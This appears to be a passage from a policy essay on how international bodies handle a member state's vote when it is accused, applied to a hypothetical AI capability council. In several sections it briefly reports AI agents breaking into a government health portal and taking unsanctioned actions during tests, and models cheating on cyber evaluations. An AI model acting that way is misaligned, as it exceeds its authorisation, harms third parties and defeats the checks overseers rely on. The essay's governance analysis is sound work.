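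The largest economies complied with many of these rulings. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against American tariffs on imported steel, and President George W. Bush removed them the following month. The European Union had been preparing retaliatory duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, which WTO rules allowed if the United States did not comply. In 2014 the Appellate Body ruled against China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and China ended its export quotas at the start of 2015. These are the best examples of the United States and China obeying an international finding they could not block.

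The members did not extend the reverse vote to appointments. Judges on the Appellate Body served four-year terms, renewable once, and each appointment or renewal needed consensus. For years this caused little trouble. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, because it objected to rulings he had helped make. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear appeals, which require three.

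Since then, a losing state has been able to block a ruling against itself, as it could before 1995. It now does this by appealing the panel report, because members cannot adopt the report until the appeal is over and no judges remain to hear it. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels found that its later tariffs on steel and aluminium broke WTO rules. Other governments, including India and Indonesia, have done the same.

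American officials argued that the Appellate Body had created obligations that members had never accepted, and that it regularly missed its 90-day deadline. They did not present their refusal as a way to escape particular rulings. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism but wanted to keep the Appellate Body while they reformed it. By early 2025, the United States had rejected, more than eighty times, a proposal to begin filling the vacancies.

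Some trade lawyers argued that the other members could appoint judges by majority vote, since the WTO's founding treaty allows voting when consensus fails. No group of governments was willing to try this against the United States. Some members, including the European Union and China, instead set up a substitute appeals system among themselves in 2020. The United States has not joined, so it can still block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's own appeals court, which has no judges to hear the case.

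An AI body could have the same weakness even if the home state had no vote on a capability finding. Somebody has to appoint the experts, pay for the tests and decide which tests count. If any of those decisions needs consensus, the home state can block it long before its developer's model comes up for review. It need not admit that it is protecting the developer, because it can say it objects to a candidate or a budget.

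### Which rules have bound a major power?

| Body | Who is excluded | Who applies the rule | What members decide | Has it bound a major power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Executive Council | The requesting and inspected states | The Council, from the names in the request | Whether to stop a challenge inspection | Untested, since no state has requested an inspection |
| ICAO Council | Any party to the dispute | The Council, from the names in the complaint | Whether a state broke the aviation treaty | No. Russia had no seat to vote from and has appealed |
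| Montreal Protocol committee | Any state involved in the matter | The committee | What to recommend about missed targets | Yes. Russia eventually complied, with foreign money |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | The evaluated country, which can speak but not block | The Working Group | Whether to adopt a critical report | Partly. Britain changed its law but did not reopen the case |
| African Union Peace and Security Council | A member that is party to the conflict or situation | The council | How to respond to a conflict | No world power is a member, and Burundi kept the force out |
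| WTO | Nobody, because members use a reverse vote | The members together | Whether to adopt a ruling | Yes. The United States and China both complied, until the United States disabled appeals |

States seem most likely to obey the voting rule when the document that opens the case makes clear which states cannot vote. A complaint to the ICAO Council names its parties, and the OECD knows which country it is evaluating. These six bodies also give no great power a permanent veto, so their members have no veto to defend when they exclude a member from a vote.

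Whether a state obeys a decision seems to depend more on what follows the vote than on who votes. Russia received help to close its factories, and the United States faced duties on its exports. Burundi could turn away the African Union's force with little fear of being made to accept it. An exclusion rule alone would probably achieve little for an AI body that could neither reward a home state for cooperating nor penalize it for refusing.

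This evidence is thin. Outside the WTO, each rule has only a few well-documented cases, and in the most prominent one the accused state had already lost its seat. The helpful features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and they may accept exclusion rules mainly where they expect losing to be tolerable. The WTO's record is much stronger because it has handled more than 600 complaints, but it supports a reverse vote more than removing the accused state's vote.

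The subject matter also differs. A government can remove a steel tariff and bring it back later, but it might fear that if it halted its leading AI model, it would permanently lose a military advantage. The chemical weapons procedure is the closest comparison among these six, and no government has dared to use it.

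## Does excluding one state help if its allies still vote?

Under consensus minus one, a single ally of the accused state can block a decision, because only the accused loses its vote. Yugoslavia had no ally willing to do that in 1992, but Russia has had one since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the European Union, Poland and Hungary promised for several years to protect each other.

### Russia and Belarus in the OSCE

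Five days after the full-scale invasion began, Bloed (2022), in *Suspend Russia from the OSCE?*, considered whether the other members could suspend Russia as they had suspended Yugoslavia. He thought Russia's violations were clearly serious enough, and noted that Russia itself had agreed to the 1992 rule. But a single country, such as Belarus, could block the suspension by refusing to join the consensus.

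The OSCE has 57 participating states, so the other 56 all have to go along with a decision against one of them. Bujar Osmani, the North Macedonian foreign minister who chaired the organisation in 2023, cited that figure when he explained why discussion of Russia's future in the organisation had stalled, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE countries don't have common opinion on issue of further participation*. Belarus had let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory, so nobody expected it to go along with a decision against Russia.

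On 28 June 2022, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that if the OSCE had no workable way to suspend Russia, members should create a procedure to "get them out". In *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE*, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2022) reported that diplomats in Vienna said a new procedure would itself need consensus. She also listed Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, all then in a military alliance with Russia, as likely to object alongside Belarus.

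No government seems to have forced a formal decision, so Belarus never had to object. Its expected objection was enough to defeat any proposal, but Western diplomats also told Liechtenstein that there was little support for expelling Russia, because most members still wanted somewhere to talk to it. Bloed preferred to criticise Russia in person rather than in its absence, and cited the suspension of Yugoslavia as a bad experience. We therefore can't tell whether the other 55 states would have suspended Russia if Belarus had let them.

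Suspending Russia from the OSCE would also have achieved less than Kuleba hoped. Friesendorf and Wolff (2022), in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE*, point out that Belarus, and perhaps Armenia and Tajikistan, could still have blocked ordinary decisions.

The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, uses a different voting rule. Armenia voted with Russia against suspending Russia on 25 February 2022, but the suspension needed only a two-thirds majority and passed. The Council of Europe then expelled Russia on 16 March.

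### What the OSCE did without consensus

When OSCE foreign ministers met in Łódź, Poland, in December 2022, Belarus was the only state to express direct support for Russia's actions, according to SHR Monitor. The large majority that condemned the war still could not pass a final resolution against it, The Independent's *European security org faces existential crisis at meeting* reported.

That majority had more success with the Moscow Mechanism, a 1991 procedure for sending independent experts to investigate human rights violations. Under the rules described in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE* (Benedek, 2025), a state that wants an investigation in another member's territory needs five others to join it, or nine if it alleges a particularly serious threat and wants to skip the preliminary exchange of questions. The accused state may appoint one of the three experts. If it does not do so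 within six days, the requesting states' expert writes the report alone. The requesting states pay the costs. The OSCE's Permanent Council discusses the report but does not have to adopt it, so the accused state and its allies cannot block it.

States have used the Moscow Mechanism six times over the war in Ukraine. ODIHR's *Human dimension mechanism*, a list kept by the OSCE's human rights office, shows that 45 states backed each of the first four missions and 41 backed the fifth, in July 2025, when Hungary, Serbia, Türkiye and the United States dropped out. Their absence did not stop the mission, but under consensus minus one any of the four could have blocked it by objecting.

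In May 2026, 41 states started the sixth mission, on Russia's treatment of Ukrainian children. Its report, published on 9 July, found that the forced transfers and systematic indoctrination may amount to crimes against humanity, according to the Finnish government's *Etyj-raportti* (2026). Russia has not engaged with any of the six missions, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *OSCE Moscow Mechanism Report* (2026).

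The experts could work without Russia's help because Ukraine opened its territory to them and gave them access to its ministries. States worried about an AI model usually couldn't offer similar access, because the home state would control the developer and often the computers running the model. Under a similar rule, ten governments could commission a report over the objections of the home state and all its allies, but the experts might have to rely on public versions of the model, leaks and former employees.

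The OSCE's members found other ways to work around Russia. After Russia blocked an extension of the OSCE's project office in Ukraine, a group of states paid for its work to continue as a $29 million "non-consensus" project. The Jamestown Foundation says Moscow saw this as a possible model for getting around its veto. When Russia blocked a human rights conference, Poland replaced it with one funded by voluntary contributions.

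But members can't choose a chair or adopt a common budget this way. The OSCE went from 2021 to March 2026 without a regular annual budget, partly because of the war and partly because the United States and others demanded cuts, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). The budget that ended the deadlock was about a tenth smaller than the last one and eliminated more than a hundred posts. In late November 2026 the members agreed on €123 million for 2027.

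The member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had not agreed on who would chair it in 2027 when their ministers left Lugano, Switzerland, on 4 December. ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026) reports that Russia routinely blocks candidates from NATO countries, Türkiye blocks Cyprus and the European Union blocks Georgia. Switzerland, the outgoing chair, proposed a package in which Azerbaijan would serve first, followed by Norway, Austria and Armenia. Deutschlandfunk's *OSZE-Konferenz einigt sich nicht auf neuen Vorsitz* (2026) reported that talks would continue in Vienna the following week. Russia was still a member, and at Lugano it and Belarus issued another joint statement accusing NATO of threatening their security.

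### Poland and Hungary in the European Union

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the members suspend some of a country's rights, including its vote among EU ministers, if the country seriously and persistently breaches values such as the rule of law. Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars the accused state from voting at any stage of the process.

The ministers can issue a warning that there is a "clear risk of a serious breach" if four fifths of them agree. The accused state is left out of the count, according to the research site Democratic Decay, so in today's union of 27 a warning needs 21 of the other 26. Before the ministers can suspend the country's rights, the national leaders must unanimously find a serious and persistent breach. The ministers then decide on suspension by a majority weighted for population. A single ally can block the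 leaders' finding by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

The European Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017, mainly over political control of the courts. The European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018 over the courts, corruption, press freedom and minority rights. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had said in 2017 that his country would use every legal means to stand by Poland. Days after the Parliament's vote, the Polish government promised to vote against any sanctions on Hungary. Under Article 354, neither government could vote on its own case, but each kept a veto in the other's.

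Some lawyers have argued that the leaders should disregard Poland's vote on Hungary and Hungary's on Poland, because otherwise two accused states could make Article 7 useless. Painot, in *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool*, invokes the principle of *effet utile*, under which a reader who doubts what a legal text means should choose the meaning that gives it effect. The Permanent Court used similar reasoning over Mosul. But Article 354 refers to "the Member State in question", in the singular, which leaves little doubt about its meaning. Even if the argument succeeded, it would exclude only an ally that is itself under the procedure.

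After Donald Tusk became Poland's prime minister in December 2023 and repaired relations with Brussels, Hungary could no longer count on Poland's support. In January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not agree to take away Hungary's vote. No Article 7 case was open against Slovakia, so even Painot's reading would have left its veto intact.

Nobody had to use one of these vetoes. By February 2024 the ministers had held six hearings on each country without deciding anything, according to DGAP's *EUCO Debrief* (2024). Neither Poland nor Hungary could have blocked a warning alone, since that takes six states. Jankovsky blames national leaders who were unwilling to defend EU values openly at the expense of relations with another member. The promised vetoes may have added to that reluctance, because governments had less reason to start a quarrel over a procedure they expected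 to fail at the end. But the vetoes don't explain why the ministers failed to issue a warning, which they could have done without Poland's or Hungary's support.

EU governments put pressure on Hungary by other means. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion of its EU funds under a regulation that requires only a qualified majority, the weighted majority that the EU uses for most of its laws. No ally had a veto under this regulation, which is separate from Article 7, although Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* credits Article 7 with withholding the money. The EU has also got round Hungary's objections on Ukraine by using Article 122 TFEU, an emergency clause that allows decisions by qualified majority. Critics told Euronews (2026) that the clause is open to abuse because it does not define an emergency.

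Elections eventually changed both governments. The EU closed Poland's case in 2024, after Tusk took office. Orbán lost power in April 2026, and his successor, Péter Magyar, had changed more than a hundred laws by November, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*. The European Parliament was due to vote in December on ending Hungary's case. Approval takes a two-thirds majority, or 480 votes if all 719 members take part. The centre-left, liberal and Green groups thought it was too early to end the case. Hungarian civil society groups, in the HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values* (2026), welcomed the reforms but called them "far from comprehensive".

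### A council of fifteen

Majority voting makes a single ally much less important. A 15-member council might make capability findings by a three-quarters majority. If the accused state and three allies oppose a finding and the other 11 members favour it, the result depends on whether the rules count the accused state when calculating the three-quarters threshold.

| Treatment of the accused state | Members counted | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
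|---|---|---|---|---|
| It votes like any other member | 15 | 12 | 11 | Fails |
| It does not vote and does not count | 14 | 11 | 11 | Passes |
| It abstains, but the majority is still of all members | 15 | 12 | 11 | Fails |

A three-quarters majority is 12 votes when 15 members are counted (11.25 rounded up) and 11 votes when 14 are counted (10.5 rounded up). The same 11 states favour the finding in both cases, so it passes only if the accused state is left out of the total. Requiring that state to abstain while still counting it among the 15 makes no difference. Article 354 avoids this mistake.

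Even under the better rule, the accused state needs only one more ally to block the finding. It needs four when it is excluded, compared with three when its own vote counted. With four allies, only ten members are in favour and the finding fails under all three rules. Consensus minus one also raises the number of allies the accused state needs by one, from none to one.

Rounding can cancel this small gain. In a 16-member council, a three-quarters majority is 12 votes. Without the accused state, three quarters of 15 still rounds up to 12, so excluding it changes nothing. Drafters could easily miss that this happens under a three-quarters rule whenever the number of members is a multiple of four.

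How abstentions are counted can matter more. Suppose two of the accused state's four allies abstain because they don't want to defend it openly. The ten votes for the finding are too few if it needs three quarters of the 14 eligible members, but enough if it needs three quarters of the 12 votes cast.

In April 2022 the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Russia and allies such as Belarus and China all voted, but the resolution needed only two thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and it got nearly 80 per cent. If the rule had required two thirds of all 193 members, or 129 votes, Russia would have kept its seat.

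A real case comes close to the numbers in the table. In July 2025, Ukraine and 41 other states supported the OSCE's fifth expert mission on the war. If the mission had needed a three-quarters majority of the OSCE's 57 members, they would have been one vote short of the required 43. Excluding Russia would have lowered the requirement to 42, exactly the number they had. The comparison is rough, since a government that supports an investigation may not support a penalty, and one that doesn't sponsor a measure might still vote for it.

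### Vetoes and a body of two

If several members have a veto, excluding the accused state removes only that state's veto. Britain or France could still have protected the United States in the 2022 dispute over biological weapons, even if the United States had been excluded from the vote. The exclusion works only if every other member with a veto chooses not to use it. Consensus minus one imposes the same condition on every member except the accused.

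If an agreement has only two members, excluding the accused state leaves its rival to decide alone. One draft treaty would have the United States and China run an AI agreement by themselves. If the United States were excluded from a vote on a finding about an American model, China alone would decide whether the United States had to halt, and the reverse would be true for a Chinese model. The accused state would have no ally to protect it, but its main rival would gain commercially and perhaps militarily from a halt, so the decision would still rest with a state that had an interest in the outcome.

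Excluding both states, as Article 15 of the League Covenant excluded both sides of a dispute, would leave nobody to vote. Each state could instead appoint an expert, and the two experts could agree on a third, which is how the Moscow Mechanism is supposed to work when the accused state cooperates. The states would need a rule for what happens if one of them refuses to appoint anyone. The Moscow Mechanism lets the other side's expert continue alone, which would again put the rival's chosen expert in charge. Instead, an outside person whom both states had agreed on when they signed the treaty could make the missing appointment.

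### Excluding the allies as well

If one ally can defeat consensus minus one, the other members might try consensus minus two. The CSCE created such a rule in December 1992, but for a different purpose, which was to let the other members direct two disputing states to seek conciliation without either one's consent. Friesendorf and Wolff report that nobody ever used the rule because its provisions were complicated and politically contested. In a decision about the war between Russia and Ukraine, it would have excluded both states but left Belarus with its vote.

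Excluding Belarus as Russia's ally would have required a new rule or a much broader reading of the old one. There was a fair argument for doing so, because Belarus had helped with the invasion and was close to being a party itself. But Kolarz (2022) warned in *The OSCE and the War in Ukraine* that stretching the rule would risk vetoes from the Central Asian republics or others. Members would then have had to exclude those states too, each time over the objection of whoever remained.

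Defining an ally is also hard. A military treaty is a clear test, but it would exclude most of Europe from a decision about an American model. A test based on expected votes would exclude states for disagreeing. And if the rule removed only the accused state's allies, the accuser's allies would decide the case. Andrej Savinych, a Belarusian member of parliament, made a similar point when a British colleague proposed expelling both Russia and Belarus from the OSCE. According to Pozirk's *Expulsion of Russia, Belarus to make OSCE meaningless*, he said that the remaining members could hold their "get-togethers" at NATO headquarters. His government had an obvious interest in saying so, but a body that excludes everyone likely to disagree can indeed no longer check its own majority.

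A narrower rule could exclude an ally only if that ally had taken part in the conduct under review. This rule would have applied to Belarus in 2022, but not to Slovakia when it offered to protect Hungary. Most allies would keep their votes, as they probably should.

### Replacing consensus with a majority

Majority voting removes the need to identify the accused state's allies, because they can vote and will still lose unless there are enough of them. Nguyen (2025) argues that the EU should suspend Hungary's vote and eventually abolish unanimity, so that no single government can use its veto to extract concessions from the others. The Council of Europe's expulsion of Russia is the best evidence that majority voting works quickly.

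Consensus rules are hard to drop in practice because members of an existing body usually need consensus to do so. According to Just Security, getting that consensus would almost certainly be impossible in the OSCE. EU governments would likewise have to amend their treaties unanimously to remove the unanimity requirement from Article 7, and those with most to fear from the change could refuse.

Outvoted states may also leave. The International Crisis Group urged Western governments not to seek Russia's suspension from the OSCE because Russia would probably withdraw. Friesendorf and Wolff expected some of Russia's allies to follow. When the Council of Europe expelled Russia, it lost whatever influence it still had in Moscow, and Russians lost the right to bring new cases to its human rights court. If a body relied on access to AI developers, losing their home state as a member could be worse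 than having a finding blocked.

A majority can be partisan too. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, whom Poland had kept from attending the Łódź meeting, accused the West of exploiting its "numerical superiority" to dominate the OSCE. That was a poor defence of an invasion, but the West does have a numerical advantage, and a government in Beijing could make the same complaint about an AI body made up mostly of American allies. A higher threshold, such as three quarters, gives some protection against a bloc, but it also lets a smaller group of allies protect the accused state. The founders of an AI agreement could choose that threshold without persuading anyone to give up an existing veto, though any of them could refuse to sign.

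## Which state is the accused when an AI model is under review?

The accused state was clear when Ukraine sought to remove Russia from the OSCE in 2022, and each case under the EU's Article 7 names one member. An AI model is harder to attribute to one state. A company may be based in one state, train its model in a second on chips from a third, and cause harm in a fourth.

### A complaint from Kenya

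Suppose states have set up a fifteen-member council to decide whether AI models have crossed a capability threshold, defined as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. An American company trains a model mostly in Texas and partly in a rented data centre in the United Arab Emirates. During an internal test, AI agents running on the model (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) enter a Kenyan hospital network and copy files. Kenya asks the council to find that the model has crossed the threshold. If the council agrees, the United States must make the company halt work on the model.

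The council is imaginary, but a similar intrusion has happened. Early on 19 June 2026, an agent of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it retrieved public and non-public data. The company said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

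At least six governments would have a stake in the Kenyan case.

| Government | Role | What a halt would mean for it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Home state of the company | Lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead | Accused, and arguably a party |
| Kenya | Injured state and accuser | Some protection from another intrusion | Party |
| United Arab Emirates | Host of part of the training | Lost rent | Interested |
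| Taiwan and the Netherlands | Suppliers of chips and of the machines that make them | Perhaps fewer orders | Interested |
| China | Home of rival developers | Time to catch up | Interested |

Kenya is a party because it has a claim. The position of the United States is less clear, because its officials did not enter the hospital network and a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. Kenya could cite the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines in its waters and had failed to warn anyone, but not that it had laid them. Kenya would have difficulty showing that the United States acted knowingly, because OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare breach only in August, so the American government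 is unlikely to have known about it in June.

The other governments have money or advantage at stake, but nobody is accusing them. If the council excluded every interested state, it would run short of voters. A Dutch company makes the machines that print nearly all the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands would have an interest in almost every model the council reviewed.

### Incorporation, training or the power to halt

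The easiest way to identify the accused state is to look up where the developer is incorporated. In the Kenyan case, that is the United States. The test works less well when the developer belongs to a group of companies. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London but has an American parent company, so Britain and the United States could each call the other the home state. A developer could also transfer a model to a subsidiary in a state outside the agreement, much as shipowners register their vessels in Panama.

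The place of training is harder to change through paperwork, but developers can split the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. In the Kenyan case, a test based on the place of training would exclude both the United States and the United Arab Emirates. If a developer trained a model at sites in six countries, six governments could lose their votes.

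A state can also have little control over the data centres it hosts. Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. The University of Oxford adds that servers in Britain could become unusable if foreign companies or their governments restricted access.

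The host state can also be the victim. Australia wants leading AI companies to build data centres there to train and run their most advanced models, according to Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. If OpenAI had trained part of its Medicare agent's model in Australia, this test would have excluded Australia from voting on a model that had broken into an Australian government website.

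The power to order a halt best fits the purpose of an exclusion rule, because the state with that power would have to carry out the finding and could make it useless by refusing. In the Kenyan case, the Emirates could switch off the computers on its territory and the Netherlands could stop selling the machines needed to make future chips, but only the United States has authority over the whole company.

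The US government might reply that no American law lets it order such a halt. If the council accepted that, states could keep their votes by leaving their laws weak. The test should therefore be whether a state could give itself that power by passing a law.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and no government can stop them all. Several leading Chinese models have published weights. It would still make sense to treat China as the accused in these cases, because it could order the developer to stop work on the next version, but that order would not stop people from running copies of the model under review.

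The council should probably presume that the accused is the state where the developer is incorporated, unless someone shows that another state has the real power to stop the developer. In the Kenyan case, that would exclude the United States from the vote and let the Emirates vote.

None of these tests covers a state that was only running the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, was in this position in July 2026. During a routine cyber test, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI said that two of the 19 events involved one of its models and the rest involved another lab's. A complaint about how AISI ran the test would make Britain the accused, but a finding about the capabilities of OpenAI's model would concern the United States.

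### Why "violation" and "dispute" fit badly

A model can cross a threshold without anyone breaking a rule. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the "Critical" cyber level in the company's own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also meets the level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

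OpenAI did not have to abandon the model when it reached this level. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, even during development. The company delayed parts of the work, strengthened its safeguards and decided that they were good enough for release. At the launch, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* repeated that the model met the Critical threshold.

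The rule the CSCE used against Yugoslavia would not help in such a case, because it covers only "clear, gross and uncorrected violations". It is also hard to see how a state would correct an ability.

Even when a model does harm, the violation may be hard to identify. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the Medicare incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By November, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had called the hack minor. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that no crime occurred.

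An intrusion does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold either. OpenAI told the Australian agency that its model had, without a password, made the server carry out instructions sent through a public reporting page. That may show only that the server was badly protected. Kenya would have to show that its hospital network was well defended, which would be awkward if the agents had got in through an old, unfixed flaw.

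The word "dispute" fits somewhat better. In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice defined a dispute to include a disagreement on a point of law or fact. If Kenya told the council that the model had crossed the threshold and the United States denied it, that would be a dispute in this sense. But the United States could stay silent until the vote and then vote no. If the council's own experts raised the matter after a routine test, there might be no complaining state. Albanese took his complaint about Medicare to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A quarrel between a government and a foreign company does not by itself make the company's home state a party to a dispute.

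The old rules would work better once the council had found that the model crossed the threshold. If the United States then refused to order the halt, it would be breaking a commitment, and other states could accuse it of a violation in the ordinary sense. But if the United States could block the finding, it would have no duty to order the halt.

### When the company concedes and its government does not

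A developer and its home state may disagree about the model. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and a few weeks later it said it believed the model had reached it. Meanwhile, President Donald Trump was calling the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. There is no sign that his administration disputed OpenAI's statement about Astra, but a government might well do so if the statement required it to order a halt.

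Suppose the company in the Kenyan case publishes a statement like OpenAI's, and the United States insists that the model has not crossed the council's threshold. The company's statement would not bind the United States, because a private company does not speak for its government. The United States could also reply that the company applied its own threshold, not the council's. Even if the two thresholds were worded identically, people could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

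The United States and Kenya could also disagree about which version of the model counts. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of whether users could trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. But its published results on Astra's hacking ability describe a special-access version, not the one most customers use. The United States could say that the product on sale is safe, and Kenya could answer that the agents in its hospital network had no such safeguards. Kenya would have the better argument if the threshold were based on ability, since someone can remove a safeguard or steal the model.

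The company's admission would still be good evidence. OpenAI had tested Astra on recent flaws in a widely used browser component, and the model found and used two more that nobody had known about. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that at least one outside firm tested it too. But the admission was not entirely against OpenAI's interest, because a company selling a tool for finding security flaws has a commercial reason to say the tool is very good at it.

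An international agreement could also make such admissions rarer. OpenAI's announcement came with delays and extra safeguards. If it had triggered a halt, the company might have preferred to keep saying that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Should the accuser lose its vote too?

If no state may judge its own cause, Kenya, as the accuser, should not vote either. Similarly, a state that requests a chemical weapons inspection has no vote on whether to stop it. The arguments for excluding Kenya are that it has already reached a conclusion, and that states may be less likely to make weak accusations if they lose their vote by accusing.

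Excluding Kenya need not change the result. In the earlier example, eleven members of a fifteen-member council supported a finding, just enough to reach three quarters of the fourteen members left after the accused state was excluded. Suppose Kenya and China are among the eleven. If Kenya is also excluded, the finding has 10 votes out of 13 and needs 10. If China is excluded as well, it has 9 out of 12 and needs 9. The finding passes in both cases, but excluding a third supporter would defeat it, because it would have 8 votes out of 11 and need 9.

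China has the more serious conflict of interest. Kenya wants to protect its hospitals, but China's developers would gain time and customers from a halt in the United States. If the rule excludes only the accuser, China can keep its vote by letting Kenya complain, or by encouraging a friendly government to do so. China might still vote against a halt, because its own developers' models might come before the council next and it might not want to set a low standard of proof.

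A rule against rivals would need a definition of a rival. Britain, Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates all have developers that build large models and might gain from an American halt. The council could instead exclude the United States and China by name from every finding about either country's models. This would be crude but even-handed, and it would prevent China from helping decide whether its main competitor must stop.

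The remaining members might then lack the expertise to judge. In August 2026 Sandle, a Reuters journalist, reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had claimed that AISI had access before release to almost every advanced model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same access. If Narayan was right, Britain might be the only voting member to have examined such models before release, and it is a close American ally.

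Other governments are building expertise. AISI agreed in May 2026 to work with Australia's AI safety institute, and it published a joint statement with Germany the following month. Voters do not have to be experts, and an excluded state can still send specialists to explain the evidence. But if American specialists say that the model has not crossed the threshold and Chinese specialists say that it has, the other members may simply believe the government they already trust. To get independent advice, they would need their own technical staff with access to the model.

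### What outside evaluators can test

Outside evaluators can already test much of what a capability finding would require. AISI gives models hacking exercises and multi-step simulated attacks, tests for chemical and biological dangers, and tries to defeat safeguards. It has also studied whether models act outside their instructions, and found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A threshold based only on ability would not cover this evidence of how a model tends to behave.

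A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. AISI found that measured ability changes when evaluators let an agent use more computing power, so a model might fail a test only because its computing budget was too small. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model repeatedly broke into well-defended systems under proper supervision, the United States would struggle to deny that the model had the ability. If the model failed, Kenya could reasonably ask whether the test had been hard enough or the budget large enough.

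Access to an unreleased model depends on its developer. AISI tests such models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Australia also plans a regulator that would evaluate models independently, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for significant penalties. Such laws would help, but a company could keep its unreleased models and the staff who work on them out of the country.

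Consent matters even after release, because the public version of a model usually has safeguards that hide some of what it can do. Before the July test that went wrong, AISI switched off the filters that block hacking, something an ordinary customer could not have done.

Evaluators do not need permission to test a model whose weights are public. AISI measured the hacking ability of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The council might therefore get evidence more easily about a published Chinese model than about a more capable American one that its developer had kept to itself. China could fairly complain about that imbalance.

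The council would also need to see others' test results. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether four American companies had given AISI access to their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on the models it was testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This discretion may help AISI keep the companies' trust, but it would leave Kenya with little evidence to cite.

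If the company did offer the council a model, evaluators would have to check that it was the one that had entered the hospital network. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code approved by both sides. This could help show that the tested model was the one the company had used. They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a determined government, and that evaluation science was still immature. They think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes can also provide evidence. But they expect verification to need some participation from the country under scrutiny.

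The injured state may not know that it has been harmed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of past tests and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed a public inbox for security tips on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, and the agency saw the message the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

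Excluding the United States from the vote would not give the council the model, the company's test results or its records of what the agents did. Kenya could supply its server logs, which might show how the agents got in but not how they would perform against stronger defences. The American government might be more willing to share evidence if it had no vote, because persuading the other members would be its only way to affect the result. But it would choose the evidence that helped it.

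The council could treat a refusal to open a data centre as evidence against the United States. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state unable to gather evidence on another's territory may rely more heavily on inference, provided that the inference leaves no room for reasonable doubt. A refusal would rarely meet that standard by itself, because the United States might be hiding a model that had crossed the threshold or protecting military work and trade secrets connected with one that had not.

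## Would the United States or China accept losing its vote?

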